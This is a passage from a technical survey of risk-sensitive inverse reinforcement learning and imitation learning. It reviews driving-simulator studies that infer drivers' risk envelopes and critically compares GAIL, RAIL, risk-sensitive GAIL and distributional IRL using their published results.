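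Each participant followed a steady leader for two minutes, practiced behind an erratic one for one minute, and then followed it for two more. One of these last two minutes, with 30 maneuvers, was used to fit the model and the other to test it. Each maneuver had a 0.025 probability of being a slowdown, so a minute contained fewer than one on average. The participants therefore had very little experience of the one maneuver that could make them hit the leader.

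The cost function had four features: sideways offset, abrupt joystick movements, lagging behind and overshooting. The learner inferred their weights from the react phases and then pruned the risk envelope. Majumdar and colleagues built a risk-neutral model for comparison by replacing the envelope with the true probabilities, apparently keeping the same weights. If so, the risk-neutral model could not account for caution through different cost weights.

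The participants drove very differently. The most cautious participant dropped well back just before each maneuver and closed up again once the leader had begun it. This person's envelope lay almost entirely in the region where a slowdown is likely, although the true probability was 1 in 40. Another participant stayed close the whole time, and their envelope contained only very low probabilities of a slowdown.

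The next table gives the error in the predicted gap for some participants. For each two-second stretch, the error is the square root of the sum of the squared misses over all time steps. An error of 9.1 corresponds to a typical miss of about 2 meters.

| Participant | Risk-sensitive model | Risk-neutral model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most cautious) | 6.7 | 9.1 | −26% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 5.7 | −32% |
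| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | −4% |
| 8 (stayed close) | 3.9 | 3.4 | +15% |
| 9 | 11.6 | 5.6 | +107% |
| Average of all ten | 5.85 | 5.96 | −2% |
| Average without participant 9 | 5.2 | 6.0 | −13% |

The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap better for eight of the ten participants. If the two models were equally good, it would do better for at least eight of ten in about one experiment in twenty, so the count alone is fairly weak evidence. The averages are almost equal because of participant 9, the driver whose demonstrations ruled out almost nothing. For this driver, the risk-sensitive model therefore predicted worst-case caution and did far worse than the risk-neutral model, so this weakness of pruning can cause large prediction errors in practice.

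Speed was another limitation. Each prediction took one to three seconds on a 2015 laptop, about as long as the stretch of driving it covered.

### The steering-wheel experiment

Singh and colleagues moved the game to a commercial driving simulator in which the follower steered and accelerated like a car. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Braking was twelve times as likely per maneuver as a slowdown had been in 2017. Participants again knew the possible maneuvers but not their probabilities, and they knew that the leader would not react to them.

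Each person had about a minute to get used to the simulator, a minute of driving for training and another for testing. The test data consisted of 51 segments of 1.5 seconds each. All participants faced the same sequences of maneuvers, which makes them easier to compare but also means the results come from only one test sequence.

Six features described the costs:

- being closer to the leader than 2.5 meters
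- being further away than 2.5 meters
- driving at a different speed from the leader
- changing acceleration abruptly
- being offset to the side
- crossing the edge of the road

Singh and colleagues used their likelihood method to fit the cost weights and the risk envelope jointly. The risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, with its own fitted weights. Both models looked two maneuvers ahead. The comparison was fairer than in 2017 because the risk-neutral model's costs could now be adjusted to fit cautious behavior.

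The table shows by how much the risk-sensitive model reduced the prediction error, as an average over the 51 segments.

| Participant | Gap | Relative speed | Sideways offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0% | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| 9 | 18.6% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| 6 | 14.9% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 10.4% | 21.4% |
| 8 | 9.7% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
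| 7 | 3.9% | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 5.0% | −2.7% |
| 4 | 2.6% | −0.3% | 12.0% |
| Average | 10.6% | 11.4% | 11.0% |

The gap predictions improved for all ten participants, and none had a result like participant 9's in 2017. The likelihood method may explain the improvement, but the simulator, the maneuvers and the look-ahead had also changed.

The last column fits the risk explanation a little awkwardly. Singh and colleagues say that the danger came mainly from the leader's acceleration and braking, so they expected little difference in the sideways predictions. They describe the two models as comparable there, with errors between 0.19 and 0.42 meters, but the average percentage improvement was as large as for the gap. Predictions for Participant 4, whom they classify as risk-neutral, improved by 12% sideways and hardly at all otherwise. Part of this could be a side effect, because every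 item on the model's menu combines steering with acceleration. The more flexible model may also predict better for reasons unrelated to caution.

### Three drivers

Singh and colleagues examine three participants in detail. Participant 2 stayed an average of about six car lengths (roughly 25 meters) behind the leader. In the fitted envelope, the probability of braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, compared with a true probability of 0.3, while the probability of acceleration was low and varied little.

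The range of probabilities this driver seems to have considered leaves out the true probability of braking, which suggests the driver was wrong or unsure about the odds. But the lower end of the range is hard to trust, because it has little influence on the choices of a driver who fears braking.

The envelope helped most when the cars were close. In one segment where they were less than four lengths apart, the risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of about 0.89 to braking, which is what the driver did. The risk-neutral model spread its probability over many options, including some that would have closed the gap further. In four other segments, the risk-neutral model was clearly better. In two of them the risk-sensitive model predicted braking about one maneuver too early, and in the other two it predicted a smaller change of speed than the driver made. Singh and colleagues attribute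 these errors to slight overfitting and too little training data, and point out that the cars were five to six lengths apart each time, so there was little danger.

Participant 5 also tended to brake early, but the envelope looks almost like the opposite of participant 2's. It gives braking a very low probability and allows a wide range of probabilities for acceleration. Singh and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about acceleration made this driver brake to keep a safe distance. That is puzzling, because an accelerating leader moves away from the follower, so a driver who feared this should want to stay close. The risk-sensitive model predicted participant 5 better than the risk-neutral one, but its envelope doesn't obviously explain the braking.

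Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths. The risk envelope was narrow and not noticeably biased toward any maneuver, and the two models predicted the gap about equally well. This is expected for a risk-neutral driver, because the risk-neutral model is a special case of the risk-sensitive one.

### How the cost weights changed

If the risk-neutral model misattributes a driver's caution to the cost function, it should put more weight on closeness, or less on lagging, than the risk-sensitive model does. Singh and colleagues report the weights of four features for participants 2 and 5, so we can check this for those two drivers.

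| Feature | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Too far away | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Relative speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Abrupt acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

As expected, the risk-neutral fit more than doubles Participant 5's weight on closeness and cuts the weight on distance by almost two thirds. Someone who saw only these weights would conclude that the driver cares much less about keeping up with the leader than the risk-sensitive fit suggests.

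It is less clear why participant 5's closeness weight rose. In the following-gap example, the weight rose because the driver gave braking more than its true probability. In participant 5's envelope, braking has less than its true probability, so moving that distortion into the costs should lower the closeness weight. Other parts of the model must have outweighed this effect, but they can't be identified from the published weights.

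For participant 2, the most cautious of the three, the weights barely change, except that the closeness weight falls by half. This probably matters little, because the closeness penalty applies only below 2.5 meters and this driver was usually ten times that far away. Singh and colleagues take the similar weights as evidence that adjusting the cost function isn't enough, since the predictions still differed by 22%.

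The choice of features is another possible explanation. The penalties for being too close and too far away are both zero at 2.5 meters, where the cars almost touch, so no combination of weights would make a driver prefer a longer gap behind a perfectly steady leader. The model can't represent someone who simply feels comfortable six car lengths back. It can only attribute such a gap to the danger of a collision, which looks larger under an envelope that exaggerates braking. With a feature whose preferred distance could be adjusted, the risk-neutral model might also explain this driver's behavior. Singh and colleagues chose the features by hand and suggest learning them with neural networks in future work.

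### Other explanations for the better predictions

The risk-sensitive model has eight more parameters than the risk-neutral one, to set the limits on the four probabilities. Extra parameters always help a model fit its training data, but the researchers measured errors on separate driving data, where overfitting would normally increase them. The added flexibility alone therefore doesn't guarantee the improvement, though the comparison doesn't show which part of that flexibility was useful.

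The experiments lack the most informative comparison, a model of a driver who minimizes expected cost under a mistaken belief. This would be a fairer comparison than the risk-neutral model, which assumed that participants acted on the true probabilities even though they had to guess the leader's habits. It would need a single fitted distribution instead of an envelope, which adds three parameters instead of eight. If it predicted the drivers equally well, their behavior would give no reason to infer a range of probabilities. Neither study tested a model based on prospect theory.

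Some of the improvement could also come from how the 2018 study scored predictions. The error averages over all the trajectories a model predicts, weighted by their probabilities, so a vague prediction scores badly even if it is right on average. The vagueness depends on β, which the fitting procedure doesn't adjust, and on the cost differences between options. An envelope that exaggerates the chance of a collision can increase those differences and make the predictions more definite. By contrast, the risk-neutral learner can only shift weight between features.

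In 2018, participants first encountered the erratic leader during the training minute, so they were still learning how often it braked while the simulator recorded them. If a participant started out wary and then relaxed, the envelope learned from that minute would be too cautious for the test. This might be why the model predicted that participant 2 would brake earlier than they did.

The experiment also simplifies driving by using a leader that ignores the car behind it. On a real road, a driver may keep back to avoid provoking the driver in front, or move closer to make them speed up. Singh and colleagues leave such interaction to future work. Since a collision in a simulator hurts nobody, the inferred envelopes may not describe how the same people would drive on a highway.

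### Later tests with people

Majumdar and colleagues planned to study drone pilots, and Singh and colleagues planned tests with an autonomous car. No later study appears to have inferred a coherent risk measure from traffic records or from people working with a physical robot or driving a real car.

One obstacle is that the most informative situations are dangerous. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* discusses designing situations that reveal more about a person's attitude to risk, but warns that people may refuse to take part if the options are very risky.

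The closest follow-up, by Chen and colleagues, also used a driving simulator. The lead car kept its speed, accelerated or braked, with the action drawn at random every four seconds over 80 rounds. Chen and colleagues criticize the earlier studies for leaving some envelopes too wide. The one envelope they show belongs to the driver they call risk-seeking, and its main boundary comes from a single moment in round 25 when the driver closed in on the lead car. If the driver was merely distracted then, most of the envelope's shape reflects that distraction rather than their attitude to risk. Chen and colleagues report no prediction errors for human participants and no comparison with a risk-neutral model.

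Researchers can study real danger in traffic recordings without staging it. In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023) used recordings of lane changes on American and German highways. They measured how erratic each nearby car was by how badly a standard model had just predicted its movements. They then fitted two versions of maximum entropy IRL, one with five ordinary features and the other with those five plus two that increased the penalty for a possible collision when the nearby car was erratic.

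The extra features reduced the error on all seven test sets, by 1% to 14%. The test sets were small, with 163 lane changes in total, and the errors varied widely between lane changes. The result still suggests that drivers leave more room around erratic cars. But Samavi and colleagues deliberately built this caution into the costs, so we can't tell from the weights whether drivers expected the erratic car to swerve or cared more about the harm if it did.

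In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared risk models on choices with stated odds. They asked 82 people online to imagine shopping for a delivery service during the pandemic. In nine trials, participants saw the chance of being coughed at on each path through a store, then chose between a slow, safe path, a fast path past more sick shoppers, and one in between. Suresh and colleagues measured how far each model's predicted paths were from the chosen ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was about 0.4 for expected risk, 0.3 for CVaR and 0.2 for prospect theory.

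For each person, prospect theory received the lowest of three scores, for expected, risk-averse and risk-insensitive behavior, while CVaR received the lower of the first two. Prospect theory therefore could not do worse than CVaR. Taken separately, the risk-averse and risk-insensitive predictions were about equally accurate, at roughly 0.3 each, so the survey is stronger evidence against expected risk than for preferring prospect theory to CVaR. Most participants were engineering students, and their choices had no real consequences.

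Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a physical robot in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Ten participants had half a second to move a handle to a target 25 centimeters away. The robot either pushed the handle toward the target or pulled it to the left, with a force set to 80% of what the person could comfortably resist. A screen showed the probability of the sideways pull, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Before each trial, participants could relax or brace by pushing to the right. Some braced more often as the pull became more likely, while others always braced.

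Lin and colleagues describe the second group as strongly risk-averse and model both groups with prospect theory. But a coherent risk measure could also explain people who always brace. In their model, bracing costs effort and guarantees success, while relaxing saves the effort but fails if the robot pulls sideways. Let C be the cost of the effort and D the difference in value between success and failure. Someone who gives the sideways pull a weight of w should brace whenever

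wD > C

Under prospect theory, w is a distorted version of the stated probability, while under a coherent measure it is the highest probability in the envelope. With CVaR at α = 0.1, w is already 1 when the screen shows 10%, so the person always braces if failure is worse than the effort. A risk-neutral person has w = 0.1 at that point and, without being cautious, also always braces if the disutility of the effort is less than a tenth of D.

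The same problem affects those who sometimes relax. A person who starts to brace at 30% may be risk-neutral with C = 0.3D, or may minimize CVaR at α = 0.5 with C = 0.6D, so stating the odds doesn't separate the effort of bracing from the person's attitude to risk. One way to separate them would be to let the robot sometimes overpower people who brace, again with stated odds. Participants would then choose between two uncertain options, and their choices at different pairs of probabilities would show how w changes.

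For now, designers mostly choose the risk level themselves or test their learners on simulated people. *MARC* (2023), a planner for autonomous cars, applies CVaR to the safety part of its cost function at a risk level the user sets. In July 2026, Tung and colleagues left testing their prospect-theory learner on human subjects to future work.

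## Adversarial imitation learning with tail-risk objectives

A designer who only wants a robot to act like a demonstrator doesn't need to know the demonstrator's costs or risk envelope. IRL is a slow way to build such a robot because most algorithms solve a reinforcement learning problem for every guess of the costs. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed GAIL, which learns a policy directly from demonstrations. GAIL copies average behavior, and two later methods add CVaR to control the worst runs.

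### How GAIL works

GAIL compares policies by what they do and where they do it. The occupancy measure of a policy π counts how often each pair of state x and action u occurs in a run, with later steps discounted:

d_π(x, u) = Σ_t γ^t P(x_t = x, u_t = u)

For any cost function c, the policy's expected total cost is the sum of d_π(x, u)c(x, u) over all pairs (x, u), so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected cost.

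Ho and Ermon prove that if maximum causal entropy IRL can choose any cost function, the optimal policy for the inferred costs has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. A learner can therefore match occupancy measures without inferring costs. An exact match isn't practical in a large environment, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most state–action pairs and the learner would have to avoid all of them. GAIL looks for an approximate match instead.

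It measures the mismatch with a second neural network, the discriminator D. For each state–action pair, D outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is that the pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrator. Apart from an optional term that rewards randomness in the policy, the objective is

min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(x, u)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(x, u))]

Training repeats three steps:

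1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust D so that it separates these pairs better from the demonstrator's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D as the cost.

The optimal discriminator is D = d_π/(d_π + d_demo). If the learner visits a state-action pair three times as often as the demonstrator does, D is 0.75 and the cost is −0.29. If it visits the pair a third as often, D is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39. The policy therefore moves toward pairs that the learner visits less often than the demonstrator, because their cost is lower. With the optimal discriminator, the objective equals (up to a constant) the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. At that point D is 0.5 everywhere and every pair has the same cost. The discriminator thus provides a cost during training, but training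 does not produce a cost function that a robot could use elsewhere.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, however many demonstrations it had. On the most complex task, making a humanoid walk, GAIL matched the demonstrator. A policy trained only to predict the demonstrator's next action never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance on that task.

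### Heavy tails behind good averages

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) plotted the costs of 250 runs per agent to examine their spread as well as their average. The costs of GAIL's policies had heavier tails than the demonstrators' costs on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Humanoid. They had no heavy tail on Reacher, a jointed arm.

The table gives the CVaR for all five of Santara and colleagues' tasks at α = 0.1 (0.9 in their notation). Each figure comes from only 50 runs. Costs are rewards with the sign reversed, so lower is better and most are negative. The last column shows results for RAIL, the method they proposed as a remedy.

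| Task | Demonstrations | CVaR, demonstrator | CVaR, GAIL | CVaR, RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 18 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | 25 | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | 240 | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

On four of the five tasks, the worst tenth of GAIL's runs was worse than the demonstrator's worst tenth, by between 34% (HalfCheetah) and 109% (Reacher). An average can hide this difference. On Humanoid, if the other nine tenths of GAIL's runs had been as good as the demonstrator's, the difference in the tail would have changed the average cost by about 330, or less than 4%.

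On Walker, GAIL had a better tail than the demonstrator, but this comparison is very uncertain. The worst tenth of 50 runs is only five runs, so a difference of about 1,050 in their average is about 5,200 in total, roughly what one successful run contributes. One fall more or less could explain it. RAIL's total advantage over GAIL on Walker is about half of what one successful run contributes. The differences on Hopper and Humanoid are harder to dismiss, because GAIL's value-at-risk was also far worse than the demonstrator's on both tasks (−2,641 against −9,840 on Humanoid), and one or two bad runs can't change that figure much.

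### RAIL

RAIL stands for risk-averse imitation learning. It adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective, using the minimization formula with a threshold v:

κ · (v + (1/α) E_π[max(R − v, 0)])

Here R is the total cost of one of the learner's runs according to the discriminator, because the true costs are unknown. The designer sets the weight κ, and Santara and colleagues used values between 0.25 and 0.75, which they found by a rough search for each task. Training now involves three updates:

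- The discriminator takes its usual step, plus one that raises the costs in runs whose total is already above v.
- The policy takes its usual step, plus one that makes the runs above v less likely, in proportion to how far each exceeds v.
- The threshold v takes a descent step, which raises it if more than a share α of the runs lies above it and lowers it if fewer do.

RAIL had a lower CVaR than GAIL on all five tasks, and its average cost fell almost as fast during training. RAIL also helped on Reacher, where GAIL's costs had no heavy tail. Santara and colleagues explain that lowering the CVaR of normally distributed costs means lowering their mean, their standard deviation or both.

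The designer sets how strongly RAIL avoids tail risk, and this does not depend on the demonstrator's own tail. Santara and colleagues say they want to reduce tail risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences". In their results, RAIL's tail was much lighter than the demonstrator's on Hopper and Walker but heavier on Reacher and HalfCheetah. If a demonstrator took a gamble on purpose, RAIL would still push the learner away from it.

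Lacotte and colleagues question whether GAIL's tails were as bad as reported. The dynamics and costs in these tasks are deterministic, so the randomness must come from the policies. When they ran the GAIL code that Santara and colleagues appear to have used, they didn't see such poor results. They also found what looks like an error in the published formula for the discriminator's update, and corrected it in their own version of RAIL. Part of RAIL's advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly trained GAIL policy.

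### How a close match can miss the tail

A well-trained imitator can still have a much higher tail risk than the demonstrator. Suppose every run of the demonstrator costs 10, and the learner does the same in 99 runs out of 100 but crashes in the other and incurs a cost of 110. The learner's average cost is 11, only 1 more than the demonstrator's. At α = 0.05, its CVaR is (0.01 × 110 + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = 30, which is 20 more than the demonstrator's. The crash has a larger effect on CVaR because CVaR averages over only the worst 5% of runs.

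Lacotte and colleagues prove a general version using the Wasserstein distance between occupancy measures, which is the largest difference in expected cost under any cost function with a slope of at most 1. If this distance can be as large as δ, there are environments, policies and costs for which the CVaRs differ by at least δ/α. At α = 0.1, a learner whose average cost is guaranteed to be within 1 of the expert's may therefore have a CVaR 10 higher than the expert's. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict the size of the gap on an ordinary task.

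Occupancy measures also don't record which events happen in the same run. For example, a driver might stay close to the leader on exactly one of two stretches, chosen by a coin toss. The close stretch has a cost of 1 and the other has a cost of 0, so every drive has a total cost of 1. A learner that tosses a new coin on each stretch has the same occupancy measure, but a quarter of its drives have a total cost of 2. At α = 0.25, its CVaR is 2 and the driver's is 1. The driver's choice on the second stretch depends on what they did on the first. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that RAIL and its successor produce policies that depend only on the current state, which can't always reproduce behavior that depends on earlier choices.

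### Matching the demonstrator's tail

The successor is risk-sensitive GAIL. Lacotte and colleagues, who published it in 2019 after a first version in 2018, want the learner to have the lowest possible average cost without a worse tail than the demonstrator:

minimize E[C_π] subject to CVaR_α(C_π) ≤ CVaR_α(C_demo)

C_π and C_demo are the total costs of a run by the learner and by the demonstrator. A multiplier λ ≥ 0 turns the constraint into a penalty. Since the true costs are unknown, the learner guards against the cost function f that makes it look worst compared with the demonstrator:

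max over f of (1 + λ)(ρ(C_{f,π}) − ρ(C_{f,demo})) − ψ(f), where ρ = (mean + λ CVaR_α)/(1 + λ)

The penalty ψ keeps f from overfitting the data. The risk measure ρ is coherent because it is a mixture of the mean and CVaR. With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, ρ gives each run in the worst 30% a weight of 1.78 and every other run a weight of 0.67, compared with 1 under the mean.

Counting states and actions with these weights gives a distorted occupancy measure, in which bad runs count for more. The learner doesn't know the costs, so it can't tell which runs are bad. Each policy therefore has a set of distorted occupancy measures, one for each weighting that ρ allows. This set is the risk envelope of ρ, applied to complete runs and converted into counts of states and actions.

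The main theorem rewrites the maximum over cost functions as a comparison of two such sets, D_π for the learner and D_demo for the demonstrator:

max over d in D_π, min over d′ in D_demo of ψ*((1 + λ)(d − d′))

Here ψ* measures the size of the difference, and its form depends on the penalty ψ. The proof starts by writing each risk as a maximum over weights. The demonstrator's risk is subtracted, so its maximum becomes a minimum. The difference in expected cost is linear in f for fixed weights and linear in the weights for fixed f. We can then use a minimax theorem to maximize over f before choosing the weights, which gives ψ* by definition.

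Every allowed weighting of the learner's runs should have a corresponding weighting of the demonstrator's runs that gives similar behavior. The reverse isn't required, so the learner's runs may vary less than the demonstrator's, which fits the aim of a CVaR no worse than the demonstrator's. When λ = 0, every weight is 1 and each set contains only the ordinary occupancy measure, so the problem is the same as GAIL's.

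The choice of ψ determines the algorithm. One choice gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence and an algorithm that keeps GAIL's discriminator but replaces both averages in the objective with ρ. With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, each discriminator update gives a run in the tail 2.67 times the weight of a run outside it. Another choice gives the Wasserstein distance and replaces the discriminator with a cost function of limited slope.

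This formulation also exposes a gap in RAIL, which, according to Lacotte and colleagues, compares the learner's distorted occupancy measures with the demonstrator's ordinary one. Even a perfect copy of the demonstrator therefore has a positive loss if the states and actions it visits vary from run to run, because its bad runs differ from the demonstrator's average run.

### Results on four tasks

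Lacotte and colleagues added randomness to four simulated tasks because tail risk means little without it. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a push to the left has a random strength one time in five. In Pendulum, the motor sometimes turns harder than the policy commanded. The demonstrators for these two tasks were agents trained to reduce CVaR.

The procedure for Hopper and Walker was more artificial. The demonstrators were agents trained to minimize cost in the original, deterministic tasks. Lacotte and colleagues then made the costs noisy, with more noise in situations that each demonstrator rarely visited. In Hopper, the noise multiplier is about 1.4 in regions where the demonstrator spends a quarter of its time and 3.3 in regions where it spends 1%. The demonstrator therefore seems to avoid risk, although it was trained before the noise was added.

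Each algorithm had 100 demonstrations. The table gives the CVaR at α = 0.3, averaged over the last 100 policies from each of ten training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. Risk-sensitive GAIL here is the Jensen–Shannon version.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
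| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

Risk-sensitive GAIL had the best CVaR on every task, but its interval overlapped RAIL's on every task except CartPole. RAIL did very slightly better on Hopper (−5,895 against −5,882) when measured by the combination of mean and CVaR that risk-sensitive GAIL optimizes. That combination was close to the plain mean for Hopper and Walker, where λ was only 0.05. On all four tasks, the learner's CVaR was worse than the demonstrator's, so these policies didn't meet the constraint that defines the problem.

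The results look better when averaged over only the best ten of the last 100 policies. The CVaR then matches the demonstrator's on Hopper and Walker and comes close on CartPole (−278), though on Pendulum it is still 1,175 against the demonstrator's 401. Lacotte and colleagues report that their method's advantage becomes statistically significant here. However, they picked the best ten separately for each measure using the true costs, which a learner in a real imitation problem wouldn't have.

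They tested the Wasserstein version only on CartPole, where its CVaR was −59. This was better than the −30 of a risk-neutral Wasserstein learner but much worse than the −208 in the table. They suspect that their networks were too small for this version, which has to clip the network's weights to limit the slope.

### Few demonstrations in the tail

Matching a demonstrator's tail takes far more data than matching the average. At α = 0.3, only 30 of the 100 demonstrations fall in the tail, and the estimate of CVaR depends mostly on those. At α = 0.05, the learner would need 600 demonstrations to have 30 in the tail. Lacotte and colleagues name this data requirement as one of the main problems with tail-based methods. Simulating more of the learner's own runs doesn't improve its estimate of the demonstrator's tail.

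Rare failures may be missing from the demonstrations. If a demonstrator crashes in 1% of its runs, there is a 78% chance that 25 demonstrations contain no crash, and a 37% chance that 100 contain none. The learner would then be trained to a stricter standard than the demonstrator meets. If 25 demonstrations happened to include two crashes, the learner would be allowed to crash in 8% of its runs. RAIL avoids this problem because it never estimates the demonstrator's tail, but this also means it can't reproduce that tail.

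### Copying a tail without inferring a risk attitude

Neither method infers α. The designer chooses it, along with λ or a short list of λ values to try. Lacotte and colleagues describe such a list as a set of risk profiles from which the learner picks to match the demonstrator. But the tail of a demonstrator's costs also depends on skill and luck, so a very cautious but clumsy driver may have a worse CVaR than a skilled, risk-neutral one. None of the demonstrators in these experiments were people, and those for Hopper and Walker had no attitude to risk that a learner could have recovered.

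The driver who hangs back by 0.4 may be cautious, or risk-neutral with a stronger dislike of closeness. Behind a leader that brakes one time in ten, both kinds of driver behave the same way, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same set of distorted occupancy measures. No version of GAIL can distinguish them, but it doesn't need to in order to imitate them behind this leader. If the leader starts braking more often, the two will keep different gaps, and the learner will need new demonstrations to know which gap to copy.

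### Later methods and benchmarks

Recent work still leaves the risk level to the designer. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) keeps a robot within safe states using a CVaR constraint whose risk level the user sets. The robot imitates the demonstrator as long as it satisfies the constraint. If conditions differ from those in the demonstrations and the constraint fails, a penalty pushes the policy away from the demonstrator, but only as far as safety requires. In *CARE Planner* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a planner for autonomous cars, a CVaR module measures how little clearance a predicted path might leave, and the planner uses this measure when selecting which of its predicted paths to train on. Kim and Choi object that ordinary training objectives reward average accuracy and ignore how often a path becomes unsafe, a criticism close to the one Santara and colleagues made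 of GAIL.

GAIL itself is still in use. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for whole-body robot control, includes both GAIL and Adversarial Motion Priors, a descendant that combines a GAIL-style discriminator with a user-written reward.

Average performance on the older tasks has little room left to improve. *SD2AIL* (2025) reached maximum rewards of 3,441 on Hopper and 5,885 on HalfCheetah from a single demonstration, while the demonstrations scored 3,402 and 4,663. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) used 64 demonstrations per task and clearly beat GAIL on Humanoid in total reward. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) learns from one demonstration that records only states, and scores each policy by the mean and standard deviation over ten runs. The worst tenth of ten runs is a single run, and a policy that fails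 badly one time in twenty would have a 60% chance of completing all ten without a bad failure.

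## Learning from the whole distribution of returns

Risk-sensitive GAIL compares a learner with a demonstrator by their average return and their CVaR at one level, but very different distributions can share both numbers. Suppose one agent's runs score 0, 5, 5 and 10 equally often and another's score 0, 4, 8 and 8. Both agents average 5 and score 0 in their worst quarter of runs, but only the first reaches 10. Two recent methods compare the full distributions instead, one to infer rewards and the other to learn a policy.

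Both use rewards instead of costs, so higher numbers are now better. The return of a run is its total reward. CVaR at level α becomes the mean of the lowest fraction α of returns, and a cautious agent tries to raise it.

### Random rewards and stochastic dominance

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) treats the reward itself as random. For example, a robot hand that grips a fragile object the same way twice may succeed the first time and damage the object the second time. The method therefore infers a distribution of rewards for each state and action. It learns offline from recorded demonstrations, without a simulator.

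Ordinary IRL looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's expected return is at least as high as the learner's. This comparison can't reveal how much the rewards vary, because it uses only their means. Wu and colleagues replace it with first-order stochastic dominance. The demonstrator's return Z_E dominates the learner's return Z_π if

P(Z_E ≤ z) ≤ P(Z_π ≤ z) for every z

In other words, the demonstrator is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given score. So every quantile of the demonstrator's return is at least as high as the learner's. The demonstrator's expected utility is also at least as high under any increasing utility function, whether it describes a cautious person or a gambler.

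The loss measures how far the returns are from this condition:

L = ∫₀¹ max(F_π⁻¹(v) − F_E⁻¹(v), 0) dv

F⁻¹(v) is the v-quantile of the return, so L adds up the amounts by which the learner's quantiles exceed the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator's return is 4 or 6 with equal probability, and the learner's is 2 or 8 with equal probability. The means are equal, so ordinary IRL would have nothing to correct. But the learner's return is 2 higher in the upper half of the distribution, so the loss is ½ × 2 = 1.

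A neural network outputs the parameters of each reward distribution, such as its mean and standard deviation. Training repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the quantiles of the current policy's return.
2. Change the policy to raise a risk measure of that return.
3. Change the reward distributions to reduce L, with a penalty for moving away from a prior chosen by the designer.

Step 2 is a compromise. In the exact problem, the policy would be trained to increase L by raising the quantiles where the learner is already ahead. The algorithm can't observe which quantiles those are during training, so Wu and colleagues use a distortion risk measure, a weighted average of all the quantiles with fixed weights. Spectral risk measures are the risk-averse distortion risk measures. If one distribution scores at least as well as another under every distortion risk measure, it dominates the other, but the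 algorithm uses only one measure, which isn't enough to guarantee dominance.

In the main experiments, that measure is CVaR at 0.05. In the example with returns of 2 and 8, the exact objective would raise the upper half of the learner's returns, while CVaR at 0.05 raises only the lowest 5%. The learner's caution therefore comes from the designer's choice of measure rather than from the demonstrations.

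Wu and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the reward objective falls below ε after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so making that average ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The proof covers an idealized version of the algorithm that solves the policy step exactly and applies the risk measure stage by stage, like the nested measures in the two-stretch example. It guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the reward parameters no longer improve the objective. That point need not be the best solution or the true reward.

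### Results for mazes, mice and robots

The first test was a 5-by-5 grid with two goals. One goal gave a reliable reward, while the other's reward was normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A simulated cautious agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method identified both goals and the variance of the noisy one from these demonstrations. A Bayesian IRL method that matched only means missed the variance and wrongly inferred a high reward in a corner that had none.

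The demonstrations alone can't have supplied all this information. By the earlier formula for normal distributions, the noisy goal has the same CVaR at 0.05 as a guaranteed reward of −1.06, so an agent that maximizes this CVaR would avoid both equally. The prior and the assumed family of distributions have to help separate the mean from the spread. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method recovers a reward distribution compatible with the demonstrations under these assumptions, rather than a unique true one.

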